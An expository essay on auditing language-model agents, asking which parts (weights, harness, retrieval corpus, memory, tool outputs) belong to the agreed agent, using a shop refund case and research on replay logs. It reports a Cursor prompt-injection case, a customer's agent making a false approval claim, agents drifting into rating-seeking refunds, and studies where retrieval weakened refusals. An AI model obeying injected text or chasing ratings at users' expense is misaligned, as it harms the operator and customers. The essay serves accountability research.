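# Where an AI agent ends and its environment begins: retrieval, memory and tool outputs

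## What an auditor compares an AI agent with

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as looking up records, running code, sending messages or moving money. When an agent does something that the people who run it did not want, somebody has to work out what happened and who is responsible. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls this work auditing and describes it as reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence.

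To claim that an agent deviated, an auditor needs a reference agent, which is an account of how the agreed agent would have behaved given the same inputs. For an ordinary program, a version number is usually enough to specify it. An AI agent is harder to specify because much of what shapes its behaviour lies outside any program, in documents it looks up, notes from earlier conversations and replies from other companies' systems. The auditor has to decide which of these belong to the agreed agent and which belong to its environment.

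### The parts of an agent

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output. The context is all the text and other material the model receives for one call. The model's weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training, determine what the function computes. The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness, the code around the model, has to carry the conversation forward and act on the output. It assembles the model's context, runs its tools, and reads and writes its memory. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness".

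An online shop, for example, might run a support agent. The shop is the operator, the organisation that runs the agent and answers for it. Someone at the shop wrote the agent's instructions, a standing text about how to treat customers and which rules to follow. The agent also has tools, which are functions the model can request by name, such as one that looks up an order and another that pays a refund. A retriever searches the retrieval corpus, here the shop's policy documents and help pages, and copies the passages that best match the question into the context. The agent's persistent memory consists of records that last from one session to the next, which the agent can read later and usually writes itself.

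A customer asks to return a kettle. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes the loop that mainstream harnesses share, and the shop's agent would follow it roughly like this. The harness builds the system prompt, the block of text at the head of the context, from the agent's role, its memory, notes on how to use each tool, and rules of behaviour. It adds the customer's message and the passage on returns that the retriever has found, then calls the model. The model outputs either a final reply or a request to use a tool, and here it requests an order lookup. The model can only produce text, so the harness runs the lookup and appends the result, which shows that the kettle arrived twelve days ago. On the next call, the model requests the refund tool, with an order number and an amount. The harness pays the refund, and one more call produces the reply to the customer.

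OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* gives a similar account of Codex, the company's coding agent. The prompt keeps growing because each call sends the whole conversation back to the model. OpenAI notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn and use up the context window, the most text a model can handle in a call. Harnesses therefore compact the context when it gets too long, replacing older material with a summary.

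The weights alone don't settle how an agent behaves, though they would be a convenient reference because anyone can name and copy a file of weights. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, cite a test of 50 mobile programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. They caution that this comparison did not equalise computing effort. In a more tightly controlled comparison on 169 programming tasks, with the model held fixed, a single package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. The reference agent therefore has to include at least the harness as well as the weights.

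### Checking a machine against its reference

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) described a method for this kind of comparison long before language models could run tools. The system is meant for networks whose machines, or nodes, belong to different organisations with little reason to trust each other. It detects when a node breaks the common protocol and produces evidence that a third party can check.

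A toy protocol illustrates the problem. A server has 10 units of storage to hand out. A client asks for k units, the server grants them if that many are free, and the client later releases them. Suppose one client holds 8 units and another asks for 5. The server should wait until enough units are released. Granting the 5 at once would break the protocol, although the same message would have been correct when all 10 units were free.

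PeerReview treats the part of each node that it checks as a deterministic state machine, meaning that the same starting state and sequence of inputs always produce the same outputs and final state. The node logs all its inputs and outputs in order and periodically saves snapshots, which are copies of its state from which a run can restart.

To stop a node from rewriting its log, the designers chain the entries together. Entry k has a sequence number sₖ, a type tₖ and some content cₖ, and the node computes for it the value

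hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ))

where ‖ means joining pieces of data end to end and H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reproduce from different data. Since each fingerprint goes into the next, a change to entry 15 alters the fingerprint of entry 16 and of every later one. The node signs its latest fingerprint and hands it to other nodes. If it cannot afterwards produce a log that leads to that fingerprint, the signed value is proof of tampering. (A further exchange of signed messages keeps nodes from inventing or dropping entries for what they sent each other.)

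Other nodes, called witnesses, do the auditing. A witness asks for all log entries since its last audit and checks them against the signed fingerprints. It starts its own copy of the reference implementation, the software the node should be running, and loads a recent snapshot into it. Then it feeds in the logged inputs and compares the results with the logged outputs. Because the machine is deterministic, any mismatch means that the node is faulty, and anyone who doubts the witness can repeat the replay. Nobody has to write a formal specification of good behaviour, because the witness uses the reference implementation instead.

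In the later paper *Accountable Virtual Machines*, Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues extended the method to unmodified programs and tried it on the online game Counterstrike. Their design can detect all 26 real cheats they downloaded, without prior knowledge of how any of them works.

This sort of audit checks behaviour against code, state and input, though people often summarise it as a comparison of code with behaviour, treating everything that is not code as input. In the toy protocol, the code is the rule for granting units, the input is the request for 5, and the state is the number of units still free. Without the state, the auditor cannot tell a correct grant from a faulty one. The witness can also check state more fully than input. A witness who has an earlier snapshot and the inputs since then can compute what the present state should be, so a node cannot excuse a bad grant by pointing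 to its own wrong count.

Inputs from outside the network get no such check. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Replay would not catch the error, so an auditor would need data from another station or a satellite image. They let the designer choose which parts of a node go into the state machine. Including more parts makes more faults detectable, but auditors can read everything inside, so private material should stay out. When they applied PeerReview to an email system, they put the shared storage layer inside the state machine and left the encryption and mailbox functions outside.

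### When the node is a language-model agent

For an AI agent, configuration takes the place of code. It covers what the operator fixes and can name before a run: weights, instructions, tool list, retriever settings and harness code. State is what the agent carries from one step or session to the next and can change by running, such as the conversation so far. Input is what reaches the agent from outside during a run, such as the customer's message. These examples are uncontroversial, but auditors could disagree about how to classify the policy documents, the memory and the tool results. Even when something is clearly state, it can be hard to locate. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, observes that what looks like one memory may be spread across retrieval indexes, session managers, stored files and checkpoints in a deployed system.

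The most obvious difference from PeerReview is that a language model's outputs are sampled. The model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text and the software draws one, so the same context can produce a refund on one run and a refusal on the next. A mismatch on replay therefore no longer proves a fault. Randomness alone does not rule out replay, however. Haeberlen and colleagues already included a random number generator's seed, the value from which it computes its whole sequence, in the snapshot. Backes, Druschel and colleagues (2009) went further in *CSAR*, building a generator that lets outside auditors confirm a node's past random choices without learning its future ones. How much replay can establish when somebody else hosts the model is a harder question, discussed later.

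An operator with an AI agent's weights and harness can run a copy for an auditor to compare the agent with, but the copy is a poor standard of conduct. If the model misreads dates, the copy will misread them too, and the replay will match. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), which presents an audit layer for groups of agents, notes the same limit in accountable virtual machines, which cannot fault a node for faithfully running flawed software. PeerReview's designers, by contrast, could assume that the reference software did what the protocol required. *Audita* also claims that a language-model agent has no reference implementation. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the paper's own exact replays depend on someone running a copy.

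In a system that grants units of a resource, neither a request for 5 units nor the count of free units can change the rule for granting them. In an AI agent, the rule, the count and the request all reach the model as text in one context. The harness in *Harness^2* (2026) loads the system prompt, the hard constraints and the long-term memory into every call, each from its own file. The model may give a sentence from memory much the same weight as one from the constraints. Gertler and colleagues stress that persistent instructions are only text that the model can see, and that any mandatory check needs a mechanism outside the model's discretion. They describe a reported vulnerability in which Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had access to a database, and text from an outside user went through the same channel as trusted commands and could take effect with the agent's authority.

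A text's position in the prompt does not determine its category either. According to InfoQ (2026), Codex divides its first prompt into instructions, tools and input, and the input includes AGENTS.md, a file where developers leave standing directions for the agent. The loop in *Agents' Last Exam* puts memory in the system prompt beside the rules.

### A refund on 14 May

The shop's agent is allowed to refund orders up to 30 days after delivery. On 14 May it refunds $400 for an order delivered on 30 March, 45 days earlier. The action log has one line for this refund, listing the refund tool, the order number and the amount. At least five sequences of events could have produced that line.

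Somebody may have edited the returns policy in the corpus, so that the passage the retriever fetched on 14 May gave customers 60 days. In that case, the model applied the passage correctly, and the fault lies in how the shop controls its documents.

The policy may instead have been intact, while the agent's memory contained a note that a manager allows exceptions for this customer. The auditor then looks for the fault in the session that produced the note. A manager may have agreed once, for one order, or the customer may only have claimed this and the agent stored the claim as fact. Agents can also draw bad lessons on their own. In simulated customer service, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found an agent that had come to link refunds with high ratings and offered refunds to people who had not asked for them. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for this kind of drift, includes cases where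 an agent remembers full refunds for lost parcels and may extend them to customers who signed for their goods.

A third possibility is that the order tool returned 20 April as the delivery date. Given that date, the refund was well within the limit, and any reference agent would have paid it. The fault then lies with the order system or its supplier, which is in the same position as the weather station.

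The customer may also have used an agent, which may have written that the shop had approved the refund the week before. If the claim was false, the customer's side misled the shop. Whether the shop's agent also deviated depends on what the shop had told it about such claims. If its instructions didn't cover them, the refund may have gone against the purpose of the instructions without breaking them. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge the same gap for protocols, where a node can obey the letter of a rule while defeating its intent.

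Finally, the context may have correctly shown a 30-day limit, a delivery on 30 March and no exceptions, but the model requested the refund anyway. That is a model error, though the shop may share the blame for letting the model issue refunds without a date check in the harness.

The edited policy is the clearest example of why an auditor must first decide where the agent ends and its environment begins. If the agreed documents are part of the reference agent, then on 14 May the shop was running a different agent from the agreed one, which is a deviation. If the documents are input, the agent did what it should have done with what it received. The memory entry raises the same problem, and the next section covers rival rules for settling it.

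Asking a careful reader or another language model to find the mistake in the transcript, instead of making these comparisons, has had discouraging results so far. Du and Chen cite Who&When, a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems, where the best such methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the responsible step in 14.2%. The task should be easier with a single support agent and a short transcript, but nothing in that transcript would show that the delivery date was wrong or that the policy had given 30 days the week before.

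## Ways to draw the line between agent and environment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Its theory separates an agent from its environment, so researchers have long had to decide where the agent ends. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), defines the agent as the learner and decision maker and the environment as everything outside it. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new situation.

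The boundary between agent and environment need not match the physical boundary of a machine or body. Sutton and Barto usually count a robot's motors, joints and sensors as environment, along with a person's muscles. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they give the general rule that "anything that cannot be changed arbitrarily by the agent" lies outside it. The rule depends on what the agent controls rather than what it knows, since someone may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. They also place the calculation of the reward outside the agent, even when it happens inside the robot, because the reward defines the agent's task.

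Taken literally, this rule gives an odd result for an auditor of the online shop's support agent. The agent's memory counts as inside because the agent can write to it, while the shop's instructions count as outside because the agent cannot edit them, even though they are the clearest statement of what the shop agreed to. But Sutton and Barto wrote the rule for learning problems, and they accept that the line can sit in different places for different purposes. One of their exercises asks whether a driver's actions are movements of the steering wheel and pedals, forces between tyre and road, muscle twitches, or choices of where to drive. It also asks whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether the choice is free.

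### What depends on the line

In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) worked out what the choice of boundary affects. A program that learns to play a video game usually shrinks the screen image before its neural network sees it, and this step can count as part of the game or part of the program. Many learning algorithms run identically either way, provided that the family of functions they learn with stays the same. The theory about them changes, including the definition of the best possible behaviour and the guarantees that researchers can prove.

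Jiang's smallest example has a learner that meets situations A and B equally often. Only one action is available, and it gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner cannot tell A from B, so it predicts 0.5 for both. If the step that merges A and B belongs to the environment, there is only one situation, its reward is random with an average of 0.5, and the prediction is exactly right. If the merging happens inside the agent, the true rewards are 1 and 0 and the prediction is wrong in both cases. The learner does the same thing and earns the same reward under both descriptions, but a standard type of theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 under the first and only 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5 under the second. The second guarantee is uninformative because no reward is below zero.

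The average reward of a given way of behaving does not depend on where the line is drawn, because anyone can run the program and measure it. Auditing is loosely similar. The record of what the shop's agent did on 14 May is the same wherever the auditor draws the line, but deciding whether the agent deviated means comparing its actions with a reference that depends on the line.

How to restart a run also depends on where one draws the line between agent and environment. A researcher can return a game to an earlier moment by restoring a copy of the machine's entire memory, or by repeating the same observations and actions from the start. Jiang regards both as valid resets, but for different boundaries. If the copy includes the random number generator, everything after the restart is determined, although the game still looks random to a player who sees only the screen.

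### Agents as functions of their history

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) uses a more abstract definition. An interface is a set of possible actions and a set of possible observations. A history is an alternating sequence of actions and observations. An agent is a function that takes any history ending in an observation and returns a probability for each action. An environment takes any history ending in an action and returns a probability for each observation.

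These definitions are symmetrical, so swapping the two sets turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. If a customer uses an agent to ask for a refund, the shop's agent is part of the environment from the customer's side, and its replies are observations. Abel and colleagues also define two measures of influence. An agent's plasticity is how much its observations can affect its actions, and its empowerment is how much its actions can affect its later observations. They prove that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. A measurement of how easily customers can sway the refund agent is therefore also a measurement of the customers' power over it, so an auditor could not use it alone to decide which side to hold responsible.

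In a second paper, *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that whether something is an agent depends on the observer's frame of reference. They take agency to require a boundary, actions that originate in the system, a goal, and behaviour that adapts to what the system observes. The observer must first commit to what counts as meeting each requirement. For example, a function that gives a fixed answer to each input is adaptive if any difference between its answers counts as adapting, but not if the observer looks only at the function itself, which never changes. The argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

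*Discovering Agents* (2022) uses a thermostat as an example. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, so under the paper's definition it is not an agent. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. Similarly, the shop's agent may keep applying an old returns limit after the law has changed, while the shop and its agent together would adapt.

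Abel and colleagues call the observer's commitments arbitrary. That may be right for the general question of what agency is, but the parties to an audit only want to know whether the shop ran the agent it had promised. This gives them a reason to prefer some lines to others, and they can agree on one before anything goes wrong.

### One agent, two descriptions

A language-model agent usually works from its state and the latest input, not from its whole history. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) models reinforcement-learning agents with limited memory in the same way. It replaces a function of the whole history with a policy that depends on an internal state and the current observation. A policy here is a function that gives the probability of each action.

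Let c be the configuration, s the state and x the input. The agent takes action a with probability

π_c(a | s, x)

After each action the harness computes the next state from the old state, the input and the action. If s_t is the state at step t, we can define a separate policy for that step:

π_t(a | x) = π_c(a | s_t, x)

The state no longer appears as an argument on the left because it is now part of the function. At every step both versions give each action the same probability. The probabilities of a whole run of T steps are therefore equal too:

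π_c(a₁ | s₁, x₁) × … × π_c(a_T | s_T, x_T) = π₁(a₁ | x₁) × … × π_T(a_T | x_T)

No record of behaviour could show that one description is right and the other wrong. The difference is that the policy π_c changes only when the shop changes the configuration, while π_t can change whenever the state does, which may be several times in one conversation.

Suppose a customer asks on 13 May to return a kettle that arrived 45 days earlier, and the agent's memory contains nothing about this customer. That evening the agent stores a note that a manager allows exceptions for the customer. On 14 May the same customer sends the same words about another order, also 45 days old. If the harness shows the model the number of days and leaves out the dates, x is identical on both days. With invented probabilities, the description with fixed policy and changing state is

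π_c(refund | no note, x) = 0.02 and π_c(refund | note, x) = 0.95

and the description with the state folded in is

π₁₃(refund | x) = 0.02 and π₁₄(refund | x) = 0.95

An auditor who uses π_c as the reference looks up the state on 14 May, finds the note and concludes that a refund was to be expected. Another auditor, who uses the agent the shop tested on 13 May, finds that this agent would almost certainly have refused the refund. Both calculations are correct, so the shop and its auditors have to settle beforehand which of the two functions the shop agreed to run.

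Choosing π_c does not show that the shop is blameless, because the auditor still has to find out how the note got into the state, as PeerReview's witnesses could by replaying the log. The equivalence also assumes that the auditor knows s exactly. A later section covers cases where this assumption fails in practice.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* uses the folded description. The agent's policy has four changeable parts (the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow), and an update function produces a new set of parts after each task. In one experiment, a simulated service agent dealt with users for 100 rounds, and every ten rounds the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its rate of unsafe answers was stable until it jumped at round 60. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. Nobody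 had retrained the model, so in the notation above c was the same at rounds 50 and 60, but π₆₀ was a noticeably worse agent than π₅₀.

### Four rules and one refund

A rule for what belongs to the agreed agent could settle such cases in advance. Four possible causes of the 14 May refund are useful for testing a rule: the edited returns page, the note in memory, the order tool's wrong date and the false claim by the customer's agent. Almost any rule treats the fifth, a model error, as a fault in the agent. In the table, "inside" means the item belongs to the agreed agent, so an unagreed change to it is a deviation.

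| What belongs to the agreed agent | Edited returns page | Note in memory | Wrong date or false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad rule: everything that shapes behaviour | Inside | Inside | Inside, if taken literally |
| Narrow rule: weights, instructions and code | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Control rule: what the agent can change | Outside | Inside | Outside |
| Commitment rule: what the operator can fix before the run | Inside | Inside, if it predates the run | Outside |

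*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of agents that change over time, comes close to the broad rule. It lists memory, tools, skills and prompts as possible parts of the harness, and treats a change in either the model or the harness as a change in the agent. Under the broad rule, the shop is at fault for the edited page and the note, whoever caused them, because on 14 May it was running an agent that nobody had agreed to. This seems fair for the page but less reasonable for memory, where a harmless note that a customer prefers email would also count as a deviation. Read literally, the rule fails, because the customer's message also shapes behaviour. If the auditor treats x as part of the function, as well as s, the agent becomes π_t(a), which has no inputs, and the shop is answerable for every lie a customer tells. The survey avoids this by counting whatever agents act on and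 get feedback from as part of the environment.

An operator could turn the broad rule into the most lenient of the four, even though it looks strict. Ordinary use keeps changing the agent, so the shop can reasonably ask for a reference that updates automatically after every change. By 14 May that reference already contains the edited page and the note, so the refund matches it.

The narrow rule is much easier to apply. An auditor can compare the weights, instructions and code with saved copies, and the shop is not blamed for altering its agent when a stranger tampers with a document. But only one of the five causes, the model error, still counts as a deviation. The rule also leaves out changes that the operator designed the agent to make. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) describes four systems in which agents learn by building up an external store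 of experience while the language model stays fixed. Under the narrow rule, these agents would count as unchanged however much they learned.

An operator can easily exploit this. The shop replaces the 30-day limit in the instructions with "apply the current returns page", and can then edit the page whenever it likes while the weights, instructions and code remain identical to the saved copies. The shop may have no bad intent, since keeping rules in documents that staff can edit is a convenient way to run a support desk.

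The control rule has more support in the literature on language agents. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defines the environment as an external module that the agent cannot modify. A compiler or a knowledge base such as Wikipedia is therefore part of the environment, while working memory and any prompts the agent can edit are not. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) treats Wikipedia as external because other users may edit it unexpectedly, but says an offline copy that only the agent may write to can count as internal memory.

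Neither test covers what the operator can change, which an auditor most needs to know. The shop's agent cannot edit the returns page, but the shop's staff can. A version of the rule for audits would list everyone who can write to each item and trace the fault to whoever made the change. That would be a member of staff for the page, the order system's supplier for the wrong date, and the customer's side for the false claim. Memory is harder, because the agent writes the note but may only be recording what a customer told it. The list of writers then includes only the agent, even though the content came from the customer.

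Under this version, the shop is excused for anything it can present as someone else's to change, so it has a reason to give control away. It could let a contractor maintain the returns page, or rent its memory store from a vendor, and then blame them when something goes wrong. An auditor would have to find out who could write to each item on the day and who had given them that access.

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* names a second criterion besides control: how closely the agent and the item are coupled. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) develops a related idea from the principle in philosophy of mind that an outside resource can be part of a mind if it does the work of an inner one. The paper turns this into a limit on delay. A store that takes 100 milliseconds to answer over a network is a tool the agent consults, while one that answers in 100 microseconds within the same process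 can become part of its working memory. At twenty look-ups per turn, the total delay is two seconds for the slow store and two milliseconds for the fast one, so an agent with the slow store has to ration its look-ups. This may be a good account of how agents use memory, but it would be easy to abuse as a rule for auditors, because the shop could take its notes out of the agent by moving them to a slower server.

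The commitment rule relies on a published hash, which fixes a piece of content without revealing it, so that later changes can be detected. The agreed agent consists of whatever the operator can fix in this way before the run. This includes the returns page and the memory as it stands at the start, but not the order tool's answer, which does not exist yet. If the shop committed on 1 May to a page with a 30-day limit and the agent read a 60-day limit on 14 May, the hashes differ and the shop is at fault. The note in memory is harder to trace because the shop had committed to a memory that already contained it, so that day's run shows no deviation. To find the fault, the auditor has to go back through earlier commitments to the session in which the note first appeared.

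This rule makes the operator take a position before it knows how the run will turn out, but the operator still chooses what to commit to and when. The shop could publish a new hash seconds before every run, and so commit to whatever somebody had just edited. It could leave out the returns page by calling it live information, or commit to the page's address but not its text. If another company hosts the model, the shop has no weights to hash, and a literal reading of the rule would count the model as part of the environment and excuse its errors. A hash also shows only that a text is unchanged, so a shop that commits to a mistaken policy passes the check.

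The parties can close most of these gaps by agreeing beforehand on a minimum list of items, including the model, and on how much notice the shop must give before it changes one. The narrow rule is much harder to repair, because moving text from the instructions to a document doesn't violate it. Commitments still don't identify who wrote the note or the edit, so an auditor would also need the list of writers from the control rule.

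### Where an item sits and what it does

Names such as "memory" and "retrieval corpus" tell an auditor where something sits, and it is tempting to classify items by these names alone. The position paper *Where It Lives Is Not What It Is* argues against this. Its subject is retained adaptation, meaning anything a system keeps as a result of experience or correction that can affect its later behaviour. The paper proposes recording four properties for each such item:

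- The storage substrate is the place where the item sits, such as a file, a database or a code repository.
- The representational form is prose, symbolic material such as code, or learned numbers such as weights. An auditor can read prose and test code, but can usually only probe learned numbers by watching what they do.
- The lineage is the set of sources from which the item derives, which shows what needs replacing when a source changes.
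- The behavioural authority covers who or what uses the item, through which channel, and with what force. The force may be advice, instruction, enforcement, influence on what the system selects next, or material for training.

The paper's example is a coding agent that keeps installing incompatible software packages. The system could retain the lesson as a written reflection, a project workflow, a script that blocks conflicting versions, or learned scoring weights. All of these might be called "memory", but they fail in different ways and need different repairs.

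After the refund of 14 May, the shop might want its agent to grant exceptions only when the order record shows a manager's approval. It could store this rule as a note that the agent may or may not look up, as a line in the instructions, or as a check in the harness that blocks the payment. The note and the check could be files in the same repository, but if another improper refund went through, it would suggest a different fault in each case. With the note, the model had ignored the advice or never seen it, while with the check, the shop's code had a bug.

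Lineage matters when one item is a copy of another. Suppose the agent summarised the edited returns page in its memory while the page allowed 60 days, and the shop then restored the 30-day limit. An auditor who compares the page with the agreed version finds nothing wrong, but the agent keeps paying refunds based on the 60-day limit in its summary.

Something in the environment can also do the same job as something inside the agent. Martin and colleagues trained simple agents to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid, with or without a visible path on the ground. An agent with 16 learnable weights per action earned more reward when it could see the shortest path than an agent with 64 weights and no path. In another experiment, the path was the agent's own fading trail, and they still found a significant benefit at one of the sizes they tested. The trail would ordinarily count as part of the environment,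 but it served partly as memory.

A support agent might write "exception agreed" in the comment field of an order record and read it back a week later through the order tool. Under the control rule as the survey states it, the comment is inside the agent because the agent can modify it, whereas under the narrow rule it is a tool output. An operator who commits only to the files labelled "memory" would miss the comment.

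Authority is the hardest of the four properties to establish for a language model, because the model may treat advice as an instruction. *Your Agent May Misevolve* tested this with 40 hand-written cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a record of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. An answer counted as unsafe if it pursued good ratings at the expense of the user or the business. None of the tested models gave an unsafe answer without the records, but the average unsafe rate with them was 71.8%. The rate fell to 51.4% when the prompt described the records as reference material only and told the model to decide independently. That change removed less than a third of the effect, so an auditor cannot assume that a model treated a note as advice just because the note was labelled that way.

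*Where It Lives Is Not What It Is* reports no empirical test of its vocabulary, and it leaves open whether different reviewers would classify the same item the same way. That could matter a lot in a dispute, where the shop's expert might classify the note about exceptions as advice and the customer's expert as an instruction.

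## Retrieval: documents the agent looks up

Several pieces of software handle the shop's returns page before it reaches the model, and a change to any one of them could have led to the 14 May refund. An auditor therefore has to decide for each piece, rather than for retrieval as a whole, whether it belongs to the agreed agent.

### From a page to the context

Before any customer writes, the shop's software splits each document into passages. For *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) split English Wikipedia by paragraph into 20,464,398 passages. Where the software splits a document can matter. If one paragraph gives customers 60 days and the next limits this to orders placed in December, the agent may retrieve the offer without the restriction.

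An embedding model, a neural network separate from the agent's own model, then turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. The software stores the vectors in an index, which lets it find the ones near a given point without checking every one.

During the conversation, the harness can use the customer's message unchanged as the search query, or the model can write its own. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built agents that wrote their own queries and decided when to search. The embedding model turns the query into a vector too, and a top-k search returns the k passages whose vectors are nearest to it. Some systems fetch more passages than they need, then use a reranker, a slower model that scores each passage against the query, to keep the best few. Older retrievers,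 such as the BM25 method that An and colleagues used, don't use embeddings. BM25 scores passages by the words they share with the query.

Finally, the harness copies the chosen passages into the context. An and colleagues write this last step as

r = G(i ⊕ D_k ⊕ q)

where G is the language model, i the instruction, D_k the k passages, q the question, r the response, and ⊕ the template that joins the pieces into one text.

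| Part of retrieval | When it takes its final form | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting rule, embedding model, index settings, k, reranker | Before the run | Configuration |
| Corpus that the operator controls | Before the run, one version at a time | Configuration, if the operator names the version |
| Query | During the run | Output of the model, or input if the harness passes on the customer's words |
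| Passages from a named corpus version | During the run | A result that an auditor can recompute from the configuration and the query |
| Pages from the live web | During the run | Input |

The model samples its search query like any other output, so a second run may produce a different one. An auditor has to take the query from the log and judge it as an action. If a customer asked only how to send back a kettle and the agent searched for "exceptions to the returns limit", that would be a model error, even if every passage it received was correct and current.

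A passage changes category once the harness copies it into the conversation, because it is then part of the agent's state on the next call. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep state between tasks, place retrieval systems near the boundary of their subject for a similar reason. They ask which of the material assembled for one call should become lasting state that the agent owns. The next section covers records that the agent writes itself.

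### Same weights, different behaviour

The narrow rule counts only weights, instructions and code as part of the agent, so it excludes the corpus. This may be a problem, because experiments on harmful questions suggest that documents can change how the model behaves as well as supply it with facts.

An and colleagues asked eleven language models 5,592 questions that a model should refuse. Each model answered once from its own knowledge and once with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that the search algorithm BM25 ranked highest. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether the answers were safe. Eight of the eleven models were markedly less safe with retrieval. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

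The obvious explanation is that Wikipedia contained the harmful answers, but this accounts for only a small part of the rise. Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets held a harmful answer. Llama-3-8B answered unsafely in 31.5% of those cases and in 7.9% of the rest, so the total breaks down as

0.053 × 31.5% + 0.947 × 7.9% ≈ 1.7% + 7.5% = 9.2%

Harmless documents therefore account for about four fifths of the unsafe answers. An and colleagues read a sample and found that models put harmless information to harmful use, such as by turning a passage on police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. The models also added dangerous knowledge of their own that they had withheld when answering without documents.

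The experiment has two weaknesses. Only the retrieval version told the model to answer from the passages, so the instruction changed along with the documents. An and colleagues also counted a document as harmful only when two judge models both judged it harmful, which may have left some harmful documents in the harmless group.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated the possible causes by giving documents directly to five small open models, without a retriever. They asked each model 346 harmful questions with no documents, with documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random documents on safe subjects. Qwen-2.5-7B gave the correct harmful answer to 15.9% of the questions with no documents, 82.9% with the answer included, 17.3% with documents on the topic that lacked the answer, and 2.3% with random documents.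 For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures in the same order were 6.4%, 41.3%, 4.3% and 0.3%.

All five models were safest with random documents, so a longer context cannot be the whole cause. According to a majority of three judge models, documents on the topic made Qwen clearly more harmful and Phi-4 slightly more harmful. The other three models tested stayed near or below their rates without documents. This effect is weaker than the one An and colleagues found for harmless documents, although the two studies used different models and questions. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran the benchmark only once.

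The models' reasons for refusing sometimes changed with the documents. Asked about a way of causing fatal car accidents, Phi-4 refused on ethical grounds when it had no documents. When given random documents, it refused because they were about gardening and didn't mention the subject. An operator who counted both as safe refusals would overestimate how reliably the model refuses when the corpus does contain the answer.

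Yu and colleagues compared five models without retrieval, with Wikipedia search and with open web search. On one test of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% of the time without retrieval, 68% with Wikipedia and 55% with one of the web agents. GPT-4o-mini refused 96% of the time without retrieval, 85% with Wikipedia and 89% with the same kind of web agent, which doesn't fit their conclusion that broader access consistently weakens refusals. Instructing the models to check for ethical problems recovered a little over half of Qwen's loss in both settings but did not help GPT-4o-mini with Wikipedia. The comparison also changed the harness, since the models ran inside agent frameworks only when they had retrieval.

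None of these studies tested a current frontier model, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over. They still give an auditor good reason to keep retrieval in the reference agent. An operator who tested a model without documents cannot assume the results hold when the same model is connected to a corpus, even if the corpus contains nothing objectionable.

### Corpora that hold still

The shop decides what goes into its own help pages and can save a copy of every version. It has no such control over the web, where site owners edit and delete pages and a search company can change its ranking without notice.

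BrowseComp tests search agents with 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. Agents originally searched the live web for the answers. *CAFE* (2026), a paper on training search agents, notes that evaluations are harder to control and reproduce when agents use a live search service whose workings are hidden. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaced the live web with a fixed collection, which according to *CORE* (2026) has 100,195 documents for 830 questions. People verified that some of these documents support the answers. Others are hard negatives, which are distractions that look relevant.

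*BrowseComp-Plus* aims for a corpus that contains evidence for every reasoning step its questions require. This was a feasible goal because the questions were known in advance. The operator of a support agent doesn't know what customers will ask next month, so a fixed set of web pages would soon lack something the agent needed.

Even a dated snapshot doesn't fully identify a corpus. *CORE* also uses the English Wikipedia of 1 November 2023. The preparation dropped redirects and articles under 200 characters and truncated the rest at 200,000 characters, which left 6,083,989 documents. An and colleagues started from the June 2024 Wikipedia and ended with more than three times as many, mostly because they split articles into paragraphs, a step an operator would leave out by recording only "Wikipedia, June 2024".

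The retriever can vary even when the corpus is fixed. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), some agents searched the *BrowseComp-Plus* corpus through a prebuilt index, while others searched the same files with terminal commands and no index. Terminal commands produce no top-k list for an auditor to recompute. Each command is an action by the model, so the log has to include every command and its result.

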